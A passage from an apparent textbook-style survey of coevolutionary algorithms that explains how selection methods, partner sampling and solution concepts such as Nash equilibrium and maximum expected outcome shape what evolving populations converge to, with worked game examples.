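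People seem to respond to the pairing rule similarly. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had volunteers play a Hawk–Dove game continuously for 120 seconds at a time. Play came close to the mixed equilibrium when everyone belonged to one population. When the experimenters divided the same people into two populations, play moved clearly towards the unequal outcome, in which one population plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. A programmer who splits a population in two for convenience may therefore change the goal that selection pursues.

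Real populations are also finite, which can shift the balance. Suppose ten individuals each play all the others but not themselves. With five Hawks and five Doves, each Hawk meets four Hawks and five Doves and earns 6 in total, while each Dove meets five Hawks and four Doves and earns 4. The payoffs are equal only with six Hawks, when everyone earns 3. In a population of 1,000, they are equal with 501 Hawks, so the shift is negligible.

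Researchers have disagreed about how much such departures from the model matter. David Fogel and others ran simulations in which finite populations differed significantly from the theory's predictions, and they concluded that the theory loses its predictive power in finite populations. Ficici and Pollack respond to these simulations in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*. The arithmetic above suggests a narrower conclusion than Fogel's for at least some cases, since a theory that accounts for population size can predict the shift exactly.

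The replicator equation, which assumes an infinite population, treats a population that is half Hawk and half Dove as equivalent to one in which every individual plays Hawk half the time, so it can't predict which will evolve. Some theorists expected chance fluctuations in finite populations to favour individuals who randomise, but simulations gave conflicting results. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, analysed Hawk–Dove mathematically and found that chance can also produce long-lasting mixtures of different types. Someone who wants one individual that randomises can't assume that evolution will supply it, even if the population's overall behaviour is right.

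### Keeping the fitter half

The replicator model assumes that offspring are proportional to payoff. Evolutionary programs can do this directly, with the rule

xᵢ(next) = xᵢ · fᵢ / f̄,

provided all payoffs are positive. Adding 2 to every Hawk–Dove payoff makes them positive and leaves the equilibrium where it was. Starting with 40 per cent Hawks, the Hawk share then goes 0.400, 0.418, 0.433, 0.446, and continues towards 0.5.

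Many programs use a simpler rule that keeps the fitter half of the population and gives each survivor two offspring. Suppose the population starts with 40 per cent Hawks, at which point Hawks earn more than Doves. All the Hawks survive, along with enough Doves to make up half the population, and doubling the survivors raises the Hawk share to 80 per cent. Doves then earn more, so the same rule lowers the Hawk share in the next generation.

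| Hawk share | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Who survives | Next Hawk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | All Hawks, some Doves | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | All Doves, some Hawks | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | All Doves, some Hawks | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | All Hawks, some Doves | 0.4 |

The population is back where it began, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Starting closer to the equilibrium does not help. With 49 per cent Hawks, a Hawk earns 0.53 and a Dove 0.51, so every Hawk survives and the next generation is 98 per cent Hawks. Proportional selection, with the same 2 added to the payoffs, would have raised the share only to 49.2 per cent. It reaches the equilibrium because its changes shrink as the payoffs become equal, whereas keeping the fitter half gives a small advantage the same effect as a large one.

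Averaging the Hawk share over generations does not reliably recover the equilibrium, because the average depends on the starting point. The cycle in the table averages exactly 0.5, which is the equilibrium share. But a population that starts with a Hawk share of 1/7 goes to 2/7, then 4/7, and back to 1/7, for an average of 1/3.

### The 2005 comparison of selection methods

Ficici and colleagues studied this problem systematically. They used simple symmetric games in which the total payoff varies with the outcome, as it does in Hawk–Dove, and in which proportional selection leads to a polymorphic Nash equilibrium, a stable population containing more than one type. They then replaced proportional selection with other methods that evolutionary programs commonly use:

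- Truncation selection keeps a fixed top fraction of the population, such as the fitter half.
- The (μ, λ) method produces λ offspring and keeps the best μ of them as the next parents.
- The (μ + λ) method chooses the best μ from the parents and offspring together.
- Linear ranking sorts the population by score and gives each individual a chance to reproduce that depends on its rank.
- Tournament selection draws a few individuals at random and usually lets the highest scorer among them reproduce.
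- Boltzmann selection makes offspring proportional to e^(βf), where f is the score and β sets the selection pressure.

None of them except Boltzmann selection reached the polymorphic equilibrium under any conditions tested. The populations instead cycled, behaved chaotically, or settled at points with no justification in game theory. Boltzmann selection reached the equilibrium only when the selection pressure was low enough, and otherwise it too produced cycles or chaos.

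The condition on Boltzmann selection is easy to calculate in the Hawk–Dove game. Each generation multiplies the ratio of Hawks to Doves by e^(β(1 − 2h)). Near the even split, this multiplies a small deviation by 1 − β/2, so the deviation dies away if β is below 4. With β = 1, a population with 40 per cent Hawks moves to about 45 per cent and then 47 per cent. With β = 5, the same population overshoots the even split by more each generation until it alternates between about 14 and 86 per cent Hawks.

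These results matter most to a designer who wants a mixed strategy. If the tests are fixed and the goal is one candidate with the highest average, all the methods favour the same candidate, and ranking has the advantage of working even when the scores are close together. The study also does not show that these methods would fail on games whose equilibrium is a single pure strategy. The results are also relevant to simulations like the economic ones mentioned earlier, since Ficici and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour can depend on details of selection that its builders would not have thought important.

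Real programs mutate individuals as well as selecting them, so a program that reaches an equilibrium may not stay there. Benford and Lehre have developed a method for proving when a coevolutionary algorithm will reliably keep a Nash equilibrium it has found.

### Numbers games

Hawk–Dove has no external measure of quality, so it cannot show a population getting worse in the designer's sense. Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack devised three games for this purpose in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001). Each individual is a number or a list of numbers, and larger numbers are better, so an observer can measure external fitness at any time. The program selects individuals using only the wins and losses in these games.

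In the simplest game, each individual is a number from 0 to 100 and the larger number wins. According to Noble, Watson and Pollack used two populations of 25 and let each individual play 15 members of the other population. Both populations reached the maximum. But when each individual played only one opponent, the populations periodically disengaged. An individual's result against a single opponent is either a win or a loss, so the populations disengage whenever one is well ahead.

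In this game a level fitness curve is as hard to interpret as a rising one. If every number in both populations rises by 10, or every number falls by 10, all the contests have the same results and no score changes.

In the second game, each individual has ten numbers, on a scale up to 10 in Noble's account, and the designer wants all of them to be high. The program decides a contest by comparing the two individuals at the position where they differ most. An individual with a 7 in the first position and 0 everywhere else beats one with a 2 in the first position and 4 everywhere else, because the difference of 5 in the first position is the largest. The winner's numbers add up to 7 and the loser's to 38. In the experiments, populations specialised in a few positions at a time, and no true generalists evolved.

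The third game compares individuals on the dimension where they are most similar. This makes intransitivity possible even with two numbers. Funes and Pujals give a cycle of three individuals in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*. Shifted to positive numbers, (4, 4) beats (3, 6), which beats (6, 5), which beats (4, 4). In the longer sequence below, each individual beats the one above it, which shows how a population could get worse while winning every contest.

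| Individual | Deciding comparison with the one above | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | | 16 |
| (5, 9) | Second number: 9 beats 8 | 14 |
| (6, 6) | First number: 6 beats 5 | 12 |
| (3, 7) | Second number: 7 beats 6 | 10 |
| (4, 4) | First number: 4 beats 3 | 8 |

Each newcomer is 1 higher than the individual it replaces on the number being compared and 3 lower on the other. A program that compares newcomers only with the individuals they replace will record four successes after four replacements, even though the total has halved and the last individual is lower than the first on both numbers.

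Whether a run follows such a path depends on which mutations occur. Noble reports that external fitness fell in Watson and Pollack's runs with ten numbers, and that selection was favouring worse individuals, so the fall was not just random drift. But Funes and Pujals later proved that a very simple algorithm makes steady progress on the two-number version, so intransitivity alone does not guarantee failure.

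Some of these failures occur even though the final goal is right. In the second game, an individual with ten 10s beats everyone else, so it has the highest expected outcome against any mixture of opponents. The scoring rule therefore ranks the designer's perfect individual first. But it ranks imperfect individuals differently than the designer would, and selection has to work with imperfect individuals for most of the run.

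### Hard tests and informative tests

Rewarding tests for difficulty encourages disengagement. In the standard two-population arrangement, as Service describes it, tests evolve to challenge the candidates. A test that defeats every candidate is the most successful at this, but it gives them all the same result and so provides no basis for selecting among them.

Noble raises the alternative of rewarding a test for how well it distinguishes between candidates, and compares this to the relationship between teacher and student. One measure is the number of pairs of candidates in which one passes the test and the other fails. Suppose the candidates are four sorting networks and the tests are three lists.

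| List | Networks that fail | Reward for difficulty | Reward for separating pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If selection rewards difficulty, P takes over and all the networks score 0. If it rewards separating pairs of networks, Q takes over and selection can continue to favour the two networks that sort it. Noble also describes a compromise by Cartlidge, who changed how parasites were scored in Hillis's sorting-network problem so that defeating as many networks as possible was no longer always best. This reduced disengagement in simulations.

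The choice also affects the implemented concept, because it changes q. A designer who wants a network that sorts every list eventually needs P, but P gets no reward for separating pairs until some network can sort it, and it may have disappeared by then. Researchers have developed a theory of which distinctions between candidates a program needs to preserve, and they use archives to keep the tests that make those distinctions. For a designer who wants the best average over realistic tests, the lists that divide the current networks evenly may be rare in use, and rewarding difficulty is no better. If an adversary really will choose the tests, rewarding difficulty is right in principle, but tests that become too difficult can leave the candidates with nothing to learn from.

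## Cooperative coevolution and the choice between the best team and dependable parts

An algorithm can optimise for the wrong goal even when all its individuals succeed or fail together. In cooperative coevolution, each population evolves one part of a solution, such as the behaviour of one robot in a pair, and the designer usually wants the best combination. Splitting the problem makes the search smaller. If each robot has 1,024 possible behaviours, there are over a million possible teams, but each population searches only 1,024 behaviours.

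### How a part gets its score

To score a part, the program must test it in teams with partners from the other populations. *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Wiegand, 2003) divides the design of this step into three decisions: how many partners each part gets, how strongly the program favours partners that have scored well before, and how it combines several results into one score. Most programs use either the best partner from the previous generation or partners drawn at random. When a part has several partners, its score may be the average, the maximum or, less often, the minimum of the results.

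Wiegand tested these decisions on strings of bits in which the value of some bits depended on others. When the linked bits belonged to the same population, one partner was enough. With the fittest partners, the average result after 100,000 evaluations was 1,811 with one partner and 1,003 with three, because the extra partners used evaluations that could have gone to more generations. When the linked bits were split between populations, extra partners helped. Going from one to three of the fittest partners raised the result from 379 to 499, and random partners did better, at 783 with one and 810 with three. Taking the maximum also beat the average and the minimum when the linked bits were split.

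### The climbing game

The climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, shows why the way of combining scores matters. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) use it as a test in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*. Two team members each choose X, Y or Z without knowing the other's choice, and both receive the score in the table.

| First member | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z | Average | Best |
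|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 | 11 |
| Y | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 | 5 |

The best team is X with X, which scores 11. But if partners choose at random, the first member's average score is highest for Z and lowest for X. The second member's averages are −6.33 for X, −7.67 for Y and 3.67 for Z, so Z has the highest average for both members. If both choose Z, the team scores 5, less than half the best possible score. Scoring each choice by its best result instead reverses the first member's ranking and puts X first for both members.

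Selection draws the populations towards parts that do well with many partners, even if the best team needs different parts. Wiegand calls this effect relative overgeneralisation. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes the parts that averaging favours as jacks-of-all-trades.

In an evolving population, however, the partners don't stay random. Suppose that selection for Z has left a partner population with 1 per cent X, 1 per cent Y and 98 per cent Z. The first member's averages are now −0.19 for X, 5.65 for Y and 4.90 for Z, so Y starts to spread. Once most first members play Y, the second member does best with Y too, and the team's score rises to 7. It stops there because a member who switches to X alone brings the score down to −30. In a real program, Y may die out before it becomes useful, and unless mutation brings it back, the team's score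 stays at 5.

### Where the populations come to rest

Wiegand analysed this behaviour with replicator dynamics for two populations. He proved that a pair of uniform populations is stable if their team's score is higher than every other score in its row and its column. In the climbing game, the scores 11 and 7 meet this condition, but 5 does not because its column also contains a 6.

The best team is therefore a resting point, provided no other team ties with it, and populations that come close enough will stay there. But the algorithm also has other resting points, which are Nash equilibria, while the designer wants only the combination that nothing beats. Unlucky sampling cannot explain this target mismatch, because the model has infinite populations and no random noise.

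The starting mix determines which resting point the populations reach. If no partner plays Y, X earns more than Z only when over 5/16 of partners, about 31 per cent, already play X. If a tenth of partners play Y, this threshold rises to about 47 per cent. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that stores whole teams has no such threshold, because the team X–X scores 11 however rare it is. Wiegand notes that such an algorithm, under the same idealised assumptions, does not get stuck on an inferior solution.

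To test whether real populations behave like the model, Wiegand used a problem with two peaks, a narrow one of height 150 and a broad one of height 140. Each of two populations had 100 members, and each member's score was its average over all possible partners in the other population. As he made the higher peak narrower, more runs ended on the lower one. At the narrowest setting, all 50 cooperative runs ended there, whereas ordinary evolution of whole teams showed no such steep rise in failures.

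Cooperative search fails on some problems however long it runs. In a "trap" problem, the string of all ones scores highest, but among the other strings, those with fewer ones score higher. Suppose two populations each supply half of a four-bit string. Joining 11 to 00 scores lower than joining 00 to 00, so each population discards the half it needs for the best string. Wiegand proved that a minimal algorithm, with four or more populations of one individual each, almost certainly fails on long strings even with unlimited time. A program that evolves whole strings can still find the best one if a lucky mutation changes all the zeros at once.

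*Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) responds to this pessimism with an extended model in which cooperative algorithms converge to the best solution if the designer sets them properly and gives them enough resources. The two results are compatible because Wiegand's model always scores a part by its average over all partners, and extra resources do not change which parts have the highest average.

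### Scoring by the best result

Taking the maximum is the most direct remedy, but it works only if a good part is paired with a good partner. In the climbing game, the first member's expected best score depends on the number of random partners as follows.

| Partners | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 6.63 | 5.37 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 10.81 | 6.98 | 4.91 |

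With three partners, X leads on both sides. But these figures are for a population in which a third of the partners play X. If only 5 per cent do, a sample of three partners includes an X 14 per cent of the time, and a sample of ten does 40 per cent of the time. A program that takes the maximum can therefore miss the best team by sampling too few partners, even if it has the right goal.

A program could avoid the sampling problem if it knew the best possible result for each part. Wiegand considers the score

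(1 − δ) · average + δ · best possible result,

where δ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second term. With random partners in the climbing game, X comes first on both sides only if δ is above 2/3. At δ = 1, the other population no longer affects the score at all, and the algorithm has stopped being coevolutionary in any real sense.

In practice the program has to estimate the best possible result from the teams it has already tried. Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2003), in *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, tested such a bias in three problem domains and concluded that it can help in some of them. Reusing old results saves evaluations, but Wiegand warns that too high an estimate early in the run can trap the search. He also found that the right δ becomes harder to set as the best peak gets narrower.

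### Lenience, and what it costs

Panait, Sullivan and Luke argue that a program should try many partners early on and count only the best result, because a poor result may only mean that the partner was poor. Later, when the populations have converged, extra partners are so alike that they add little information.

Their lenient scheme used ten partners for the first five generations and two after that. They compared it with fixed numbers of partners from one to ten, using populations of 32 and runs limited to 17,600 team evaluations. Five partners allowed about 110 generations. By the same arithmetic, one partner allows 550 generations and ten allow 55. The lenient scheme uses 1,600 evaluations in its first five generations, which leaves enough for another 250 generations.

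One of their test problems had a broad peak of height 950 and a narrow peak of height 1,050. Over 250 runs, the average result was 960 with one partner, 1,042 with ten and 1,047 with the lenient scheme. If nearly every run ended at the top of a peak, as the spread of the results suggests, about 10% of runs reached the higher peak with one partner and about 97% with the lenient scheme. The lenient scheme beat every fixed number of partners on three of the five problems and all but one on a fourth. On the fifth, which has many small peaks, the results varied too much to separate the methods.

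Luke, Sullivan and Abidi (2011), in *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution*, found less benefit from extra partners. They used problems with 100 variables. Each run was limited to a million team evaluations, so using two partners instead of one meant halving either the population or the number of generations. The second partner didn't help on the simplest problems. It brought statistically significant improvements on several of the others, mostly with many populations, but these were rarely large. The finding doesn't show that one partner is enough for games like the climbing game, where the best part does badly with most partners, because the standard functions in this study may not have that feature.

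Noise is a more serious problem for any method based on the maximum. Suppose Y–Y scores 14 half the time and 0 the other half. Its average is still 7, but its best result will soon be 14, higher than the 11 for X–X. More trials make this worse. The best of two trials of Y–Y averages 10.5, just below 11, but the best of three averages 12.25. Trying more partners reduces the effect of unlucky pairings on X's score, but it also gives Y more chances to score 14.

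Panait, Sullivan and Luke dealt with noise in a version for reinforcement learning. Each agent estimates the value of each choice and updates the estimate from experience. A good result always raises the estimate, while a poor result seldom lowers it at first but does so more often once the agent has tried that choice many times. The estimate for Y may climb to 14 early on, but it then falls towards its true average, and the agents have a chance to discover X.

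With fixed scores, about 99 per cent of runs ended with both agents preferring X. When every team's score was noisy, 93.5 per cent did, compared with about 40 per cent for an earlier method that favours choices with high maximum rewards. Each run took 7,500 moves, although the game had only nine possible teams. These results are for learning agents. The simpler coevolutionary scheme still takes the best of two results at the end and has no comparable way of correcting a lucky score. *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) extended the replicator equations to cover lenience in both kinds of algorithm.

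### Comparing parts partner by partner

Pareto comparison treats each partner as a separate test instead of combining the results, and one part displaces another only by dominating it. Bucci and Pollack (2005), in *On identifying global optima in cooperative coevolution*, used this approach to find the best team. In the climbing game, X scores higher than Y or Z when the partner is X, so neither can dominate it, however badly X does with other partners.

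X does not dominate Y or Z either, so the comparison keeps all three and the program still has to choose a team. It can pick the highest-scoring combination it has tried. But X avoids being dominated only while the other population contains an X. If that partner disappears, Y and Z both do at least as well as X with the partners that remain, and Z dominates X.

To compare parts, this method needs each one's results with the same partners. For two populations of 32, a complete table of results takes 1,024 evaluations, so a budget of 17,600 evaluations allows only 17 tables. A program can use fewer partners, but it may then leave out the one that shows a part's value. Luke and colleagues saw only small gains from a second partner, so they doubt that the more complex methods for storing informative partners, including Bucci and Pollack's, are necessary.

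Pareto comparison is less affected by some kinds of noise than the maximum is. If Y–Y sometimes scores 14, X is still the best choice with partner X, so X survives. But a program that then returns the team with the highest single score will still return Y–Y. To avoid this, it would have to repeat the trials of the leading teams and average their scores before choosing, which requires more evaluations.

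### When dependable parts are the goal

All these remedies assume that the designer wants the best team. Wiegand and Potter, in *Robustness in Cooperative Coevolution*, question this assumption for teams of agents, where in their experience the standard algorithms do quite well. They suggest that many such algorithms find good, though not necessarily optimal, behaviours that keep working when other team members change. In his thesis, Wiegand gives the example of a robot whose motor fails, so its partner has to cope with unexpected behaviour. On one of his two-peak problems, a single step by one partner lowers the score from 100 to 68 at the higher peak, but only from 75 to 74 at the lower peak.

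Under this goal, settling on the lower peak may be a success, depending on how often partners go wrong and how much a bad result matters. If one partner is off by one step in a tenth of uses, the higher peak averages 96.8 and the lower one 74.9. The higher peak is better for a designer who cares about the average, but the lower one is better for a designer who needs a score of at least 70 every time.

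Suppose the second member in the climbing game usually makes the intended choice but sometimes errs and plays one of the other two at random.

| Chance of error | X–X | Y–Y | Z–Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 3 |

X–X has the highest average until the error rate reaches 2/7 (about 29 per cent), and above that Z–Z does. Y–Y is never the best of the three, although evolving populations can settle on it. Averaging over partners rewards robustness only while the partners differ. Once nearly all of them play the same choice, a part's ability to cope with other choices barely raises its score.

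A designer who wants dependable parts therefore can't rely on the current population to supply the right mix of partners. One solution is to deliberately add errors to the partners throughout the run, at the rate expected in use. Robustness is then measured as an expected score, with probabilities that the designer has chosen. But if a single score of −30 would wreck the robots, the average is the wrong measure. Z is then the right choice at any error rate above zero, because its worst result is 0.

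## Checking whether more search can make the answer worse

When the goal is to find the best team, an algorithm that keeps everything it finds never gives a worse answer as it searches further, because it replaces the best known team only with one that scores higher. Many competitive goals lack this guarantee, since a candidate that looks best against ten tests may look mediocre against twenty. Ficici's 2005 thought experiment separates the goals that have this guarantee from those that don't by imagining an algorithm that keeps everything it finds and periodically reports its best answer so far.

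### A correct answer that becomes wrong

Suppose there are two candidates, X and Y, and seven equally likely tests. X passes only tests 1, 4 and 5, and Y passes only tests 2, 3, 6 and 7. The designer wants the highest expected outcome, so the correct answer is Y, which passes four tests to X's three. The algorithm has both candidates from the start, discovers the tests in numerical order, and reports whichever candidate has passed more of the tests found so far.

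| Tests known | X's passes | Y's passes | Report | Report's passes on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | X | 3 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | Tie | |
| 1–3 | 1 | 2 | Y | 4 |
| 1–4 | 2 | 2 | Tie | |
| 1–5 | 3 | 2 | X | 3 |
| 1–6 | 3 | 3 | Tie | |
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Y | 4 |

The report is right after test 3 and wrong after test 5, although in between the algorithm only gained knowledge.

X's return after test 5 looks like cycling, but it happens because each new test changes the standard by which the algorithm compares the candidates. Forgetting cannot be the cause, because the algorithm still has both candidates and every result. For the same reason, an archive of old champions would not help. Intransitivity cannot be the cause either, because the algorithm ranks the candidates by a number at each stage, and such a ranking cannot contain a loop.

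### Weak preference

To say that a report got worse, one needs a way to compare answers. The table uses the number of passes on all seven tests, but a count of passes would not suit a goal whose answers are mixed strategies or sets of candidates. Ficici therefore built a preference relation that applies to answers of any form. Service's definition of it has three steps:

1. Take a context, meaning a set of known candidates and tests.
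2. Apply the solution concept to that context alone, as if nothing else existed, and note which configurations count as answers there.
3. Rank configuration α above configuration β if, for every context in which β is an answer, some strictly larger context has α as an answer.

Roughly, α ranks above β in the weak preference relation if further discoveries could always lead the algorithm to replace β with α, no matter how much it had already discovered when it reported β.

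In the example, the largest context contains both candidates and all seven tests, and Y is the only answer there. Every context in which X is an answer is smaller, so Y ranks above X. X does not rank above Y, because no context is larger than the full one. The reports therefore move up the ranking after test 3, down after test 5 and up again after test 7. By the same reasoning, any correct answer to a finite problem ranks above any incorrect one.

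Despite its name, weak preference is a strict relation. Service lists three properties: no configuration ranks above itself, two configurations cannot each rank above the other, and if α ranks above β and β above γ, then α ranks above γ. The second property can fail in an infinite problem. If X also passed tests 8 and 9, Y passed 10 and 11, and they kept alternating this way forever, then adding a few more tests to any finite context could put either candidate ahead, so each would rank above the other.

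We can also use the relation to compare algorithms. Service and Tauritz use it to define performance measures in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*. If one algorithm's answer to a problem ranks above another's, the first algorithm did better on that problem.

In *Thoughts on solution concepts*, Bucci and Pollack (2007) showed that algorithms that climb this order are vulnerable to a kind of bloat. In evolutionary computing, bloat usually means that solutions grow larger without getting correspondingly better. Researchers had seen such bloat several times in practice, and Bucci and Pollack hypothesized that weak preference might be the cause. An algorithm whose archive keeps growing may therefore have some other fault.

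### Which concepts have the guarantee

Ficici showed that, under weak preference, Nash equilibrium guarantees the steady improvement that the conventional algorithm's concept does not.

Under weak preference, the equilibria an algorithm reports never get worse, unlike reports based on averages. A set of strategies, one for each player, stops being an equilibrium when the algorithm discovers a strategy that some player would gain by switching to. That strategy remains available in every larger context, and the gain from switching stays the same, so the old set can never be an equilibrium again. It therefore cannot rank above its replacement, because it would have to be an answer in some larger context to do so.

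Bucci and Pollack use ordered sets to prove that monotonic solution concepts are convex. This means that if something is an answer in a small context and in a large one, it is also an answer in every context in between. Under maximum expected outcome, X is an answer after test 1 and after test 5 but not after test 3, so that concept is not monotonic. A designer can check any concept in the same way, by looking for an answer that stops being one and later becomes one again. The table applies this check to the six concepts described earlier, assuming that outcomes don't vary between trials.

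| Concept | Can an answer return after losing its place? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best on every test | No | A rival did better on a known test, and that result doesn't change |
| Maximum expected outcome | Yes | New tests change the averages |
| Maximin | Yes | A new test can ruin the rival's worst score |
| Pareto-optimal set | The whole set cannot, barring identical results, but a member can | A new test can rescue a dominated candidate |
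| Nash equilibrium | No, if the answer includes every player's strategy | The profitable switch remains available |
| Best joint combination | No | The better team remains available |

Suppose one candidate scores 5, 1 and 1 on three successive tests and another scores 3, 3 and 0. Their worst scores are 5 and 3 after one test, 1 and 3 after two, and 1 and 0 after three, so under maximin the first candidate leads, falls behind and leads again.

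In the Pareto case, suppose candidate P passes test 1, and the algorithm then discovers test 2, which P fails, and candidate Q, which passes both tests. Q dominates P, so the Pareto set changes from P alone to Q alone. If the algorithm then finds a third test that P passes and Q fails, P returns, but the set now contains both P and Q. A designer who watches only P will see it leave the set and return, even though the reported set never reverts to an earlier one.

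The last row applies to the solution concept, not to every program that evolves teams. A program that rates each part by its average score with the known partners can still switch back and forth between answers as it finds new partners, as happened with X and Y.

### What an equilibrium can still lose

The guarantee for equilibria applies to the strategies of all players together, so a designer who wants only one side's strategy may still see that strategy return after it has been dropped. In the valve example, suppose the engineers and the saboteur discover their options gradually. As before, A supplies 10 buildings under t1 and none under t3, B supplies 4 under any damage, and C supplies none under t1 and 9 under t3.

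| Known placements | Known damage | Engineers' equilibrium strategy | Its guarantee against known damage | Its guarantee against all damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | t1 | B | 4 | 4 |
| A, B | t1 | A | 10 | 0 |
| A, B | t1, t3 | B | 4 | 4 |
| A, B, C | t1, t3 | A 9/19, C 10/19 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

The engineers move from B to A and then back to B, but the saboteur's part of the answer has changed, so this doesn't contradict the monotonicity result. B first appears paired with t1, and that pair can never be an equilibrium again once the engineers know about A, which does better against t1. When B returns, the saboteur is playing t3 at least 60 per cent of the time.

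The last column also shows how limited the guarantee is. When the engineers discover A, the number of buildings they can count on against all damage falls from 4 to 0. This is not a decline under weak preference, which ranks neither B with t1 nor A with t1 above the other. The reports never get worse in Ficici's sense, but in the second row of the table the water company would have been safer keeping its original valves.

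The difficulty disappears in symmetric zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, where both players choose from the same strategies. In these games, a mixed strategy is an equilibrium strategy exactly when no known strategy beats it on average. Once a strategy that beats it is discovered, the mixed strategy cannot become an equilibrium strategy again, whatever else is discovered later.

All of this assumes perfect memory. A real population can find an equilibrium and then lose it. Benford and Lehre study this problem in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*.

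### An apparent conflict

De Jong's archive-based algorithm, MaxSolve, guarantees monotonicity for maximum expected outcome. This seems to contradict Ficici's result, because maximum expected outcome is the concept that fails in the X and Y example.

Ficici's result is about how the reported answers rank under weak preference, and no archive can improve on perfect memory in that respect. Any algorithm that has seen tests 1 to 5 and reports the candidate with the most passes must report X. For the two results to be compatible, De Jong's guarantee must either concern something other than the quality of the reported candidate over all seven tests or assume that tests never arrive in such an order.

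In the example, the number of known tests that the leader passes goes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4. This number can never fall if the archive keeps the leader and the tests it passes, and if a candidate always gets the same result on the same test. For an algorithm that counts solved tests, a count that never falls is the most natural reading of monotonic progress. The leader's average on known tests can still fall under these conditions, and in the example it goes 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57.

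The count is useful because it gives a lower bound on external fitness. If there are seven equally likely tests, a candidate that has passed three will pass at least 3/7 of them, whatever its results on the rest. Switching from Y to X raises this proven score from 2/7 to 3/7 but lowers the actual score from 4/7 to 3/7. An archive can therefore guarantee that the proven score never falls, even though the reported candidate may get worse. The guarantee also requires that scores are never negative, since otherwise a new test could reduce the leader's total.

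### Steady reports and good reports

Monotonicity alone doesn't make a concept worth pursuing. For example, a rule that returns whichever known candidate comes first in alphabetical order is monotonic, because an answer displaced by an earlier name can never return, but the rule ignores every test result. It is also biased in the everyday sense, because it favours some candidates for reasons unrelated to how they perform. Theorists have also studied freedom from bias, notably in *Unbiased coevolutionary solution concepts* (2009).

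Insisting on steady reports can also make them less accurate. Suppose a cautious designer starts with X and switches to Y only when X can no longer draw level, whatever the results of the remaining tests. After test 3, Y leads by one pass with four tests to come, so the designer keeps X, and switches only after test 7. These reports never get worse, but they are wrong at six of the seven stages. The ordinary rule, if it keeps its current answer in a tie, is wrong at only four, and the cautious report is not better at any stage.

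Popovici and de Jong examined this issue in *Monotonicity versus performance in co-optimization* (2009) and found that monotonicity and performance do not always go together. *A framework for co-optimization algorithm performance and its application to worst-case optimization*, which treats performance as a separate subject, cites both that paper and the one on unbiased concepts.

The harm from a non-monotonic concept depends on the order in which tests are discovered. If the seven tests are discovered in random order, the chance that the ordinary rule reports the wrong candidate is 43 per cent after one test, 37 per cent after three, 29 per cent after five and zero after seven. An individual run can still get worse, but reports improve on average, as expected from a growing random sample.

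Setbacks can be large when tests are evolved rather than drawn at random. Suppose G passes 990 of 1,000 tests and H passes only the ten that G fails. If the algorithm finds one test that G passes and then H's ten, H takes the lead on the third test, and the reported candidate's external fitness falls from 990 passes to 10. Once the algorithm has found all ten of H's tests, G needs nine more of its own to draw level. Rewarding tests for defeating the current leader directs the search towards the ten that G fails while G leads. Once H leads, the same reward favours the 990 tests that H fails, so G should soon recover.

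A designer may still be right to choose a non-monotonic concept. In Popovici's water network, a company that expects ordinary leaks wants the best average over all likely damage. If it switched to a Nash equilibrium, its reports would be monotonic, but they would be about a different question and the average would be lower. Similarly, in her photo-labelling example, a program that labels the most photographs correctly in a set of 100 may lose its lead at 200 and regain it at 300, but the designer still has good reason to want correct labels.

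How much the setbacks matter also depends on how the designer uses the reports. A company that installs its valves once, at the end of the search, loses nothing from a bad report halfway through. If it moved the valves after every report, it would pay for each reversal, so it might reasonably require strong evidence before accepting a new answer, even if that meant keeping a worse one for longer.

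## Building an algorithm that keeps to the chosen goal

The monotonicity results assume that a program keeps every individual it generates, which no practical program does. If a program added 20 candidates and 20 tests in every generation and kept them all, it would hold 20,000 of each after 1,000 generations, and running every candidate against every test would take 400 million interactions. Designers therefore use an archive, which keeps some individuals and discards the rest. The solution concept determines which ones it can safely discard.

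De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* separates the algorithm into a generator and an archive. The generator, usually an ordinary coevolutionary algorithm, produces new individuals. The archive selects which of them to keep and holds the current answer. Because the archive applies the intended solution concept, the generator can use any scoring rule that finds good individuals quickly, even one that would be wrong as a goal.

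Yo and de Jong recommend this combination, but warn that the archives' guarantees hold only if the generator keeps supplying sufficiently varied individuals, and that nobody had proved how fast the answer would improve. An archive can stop the answer from getting worse, but any improvement depends on the generator finding a better one.

### Remembering past champions

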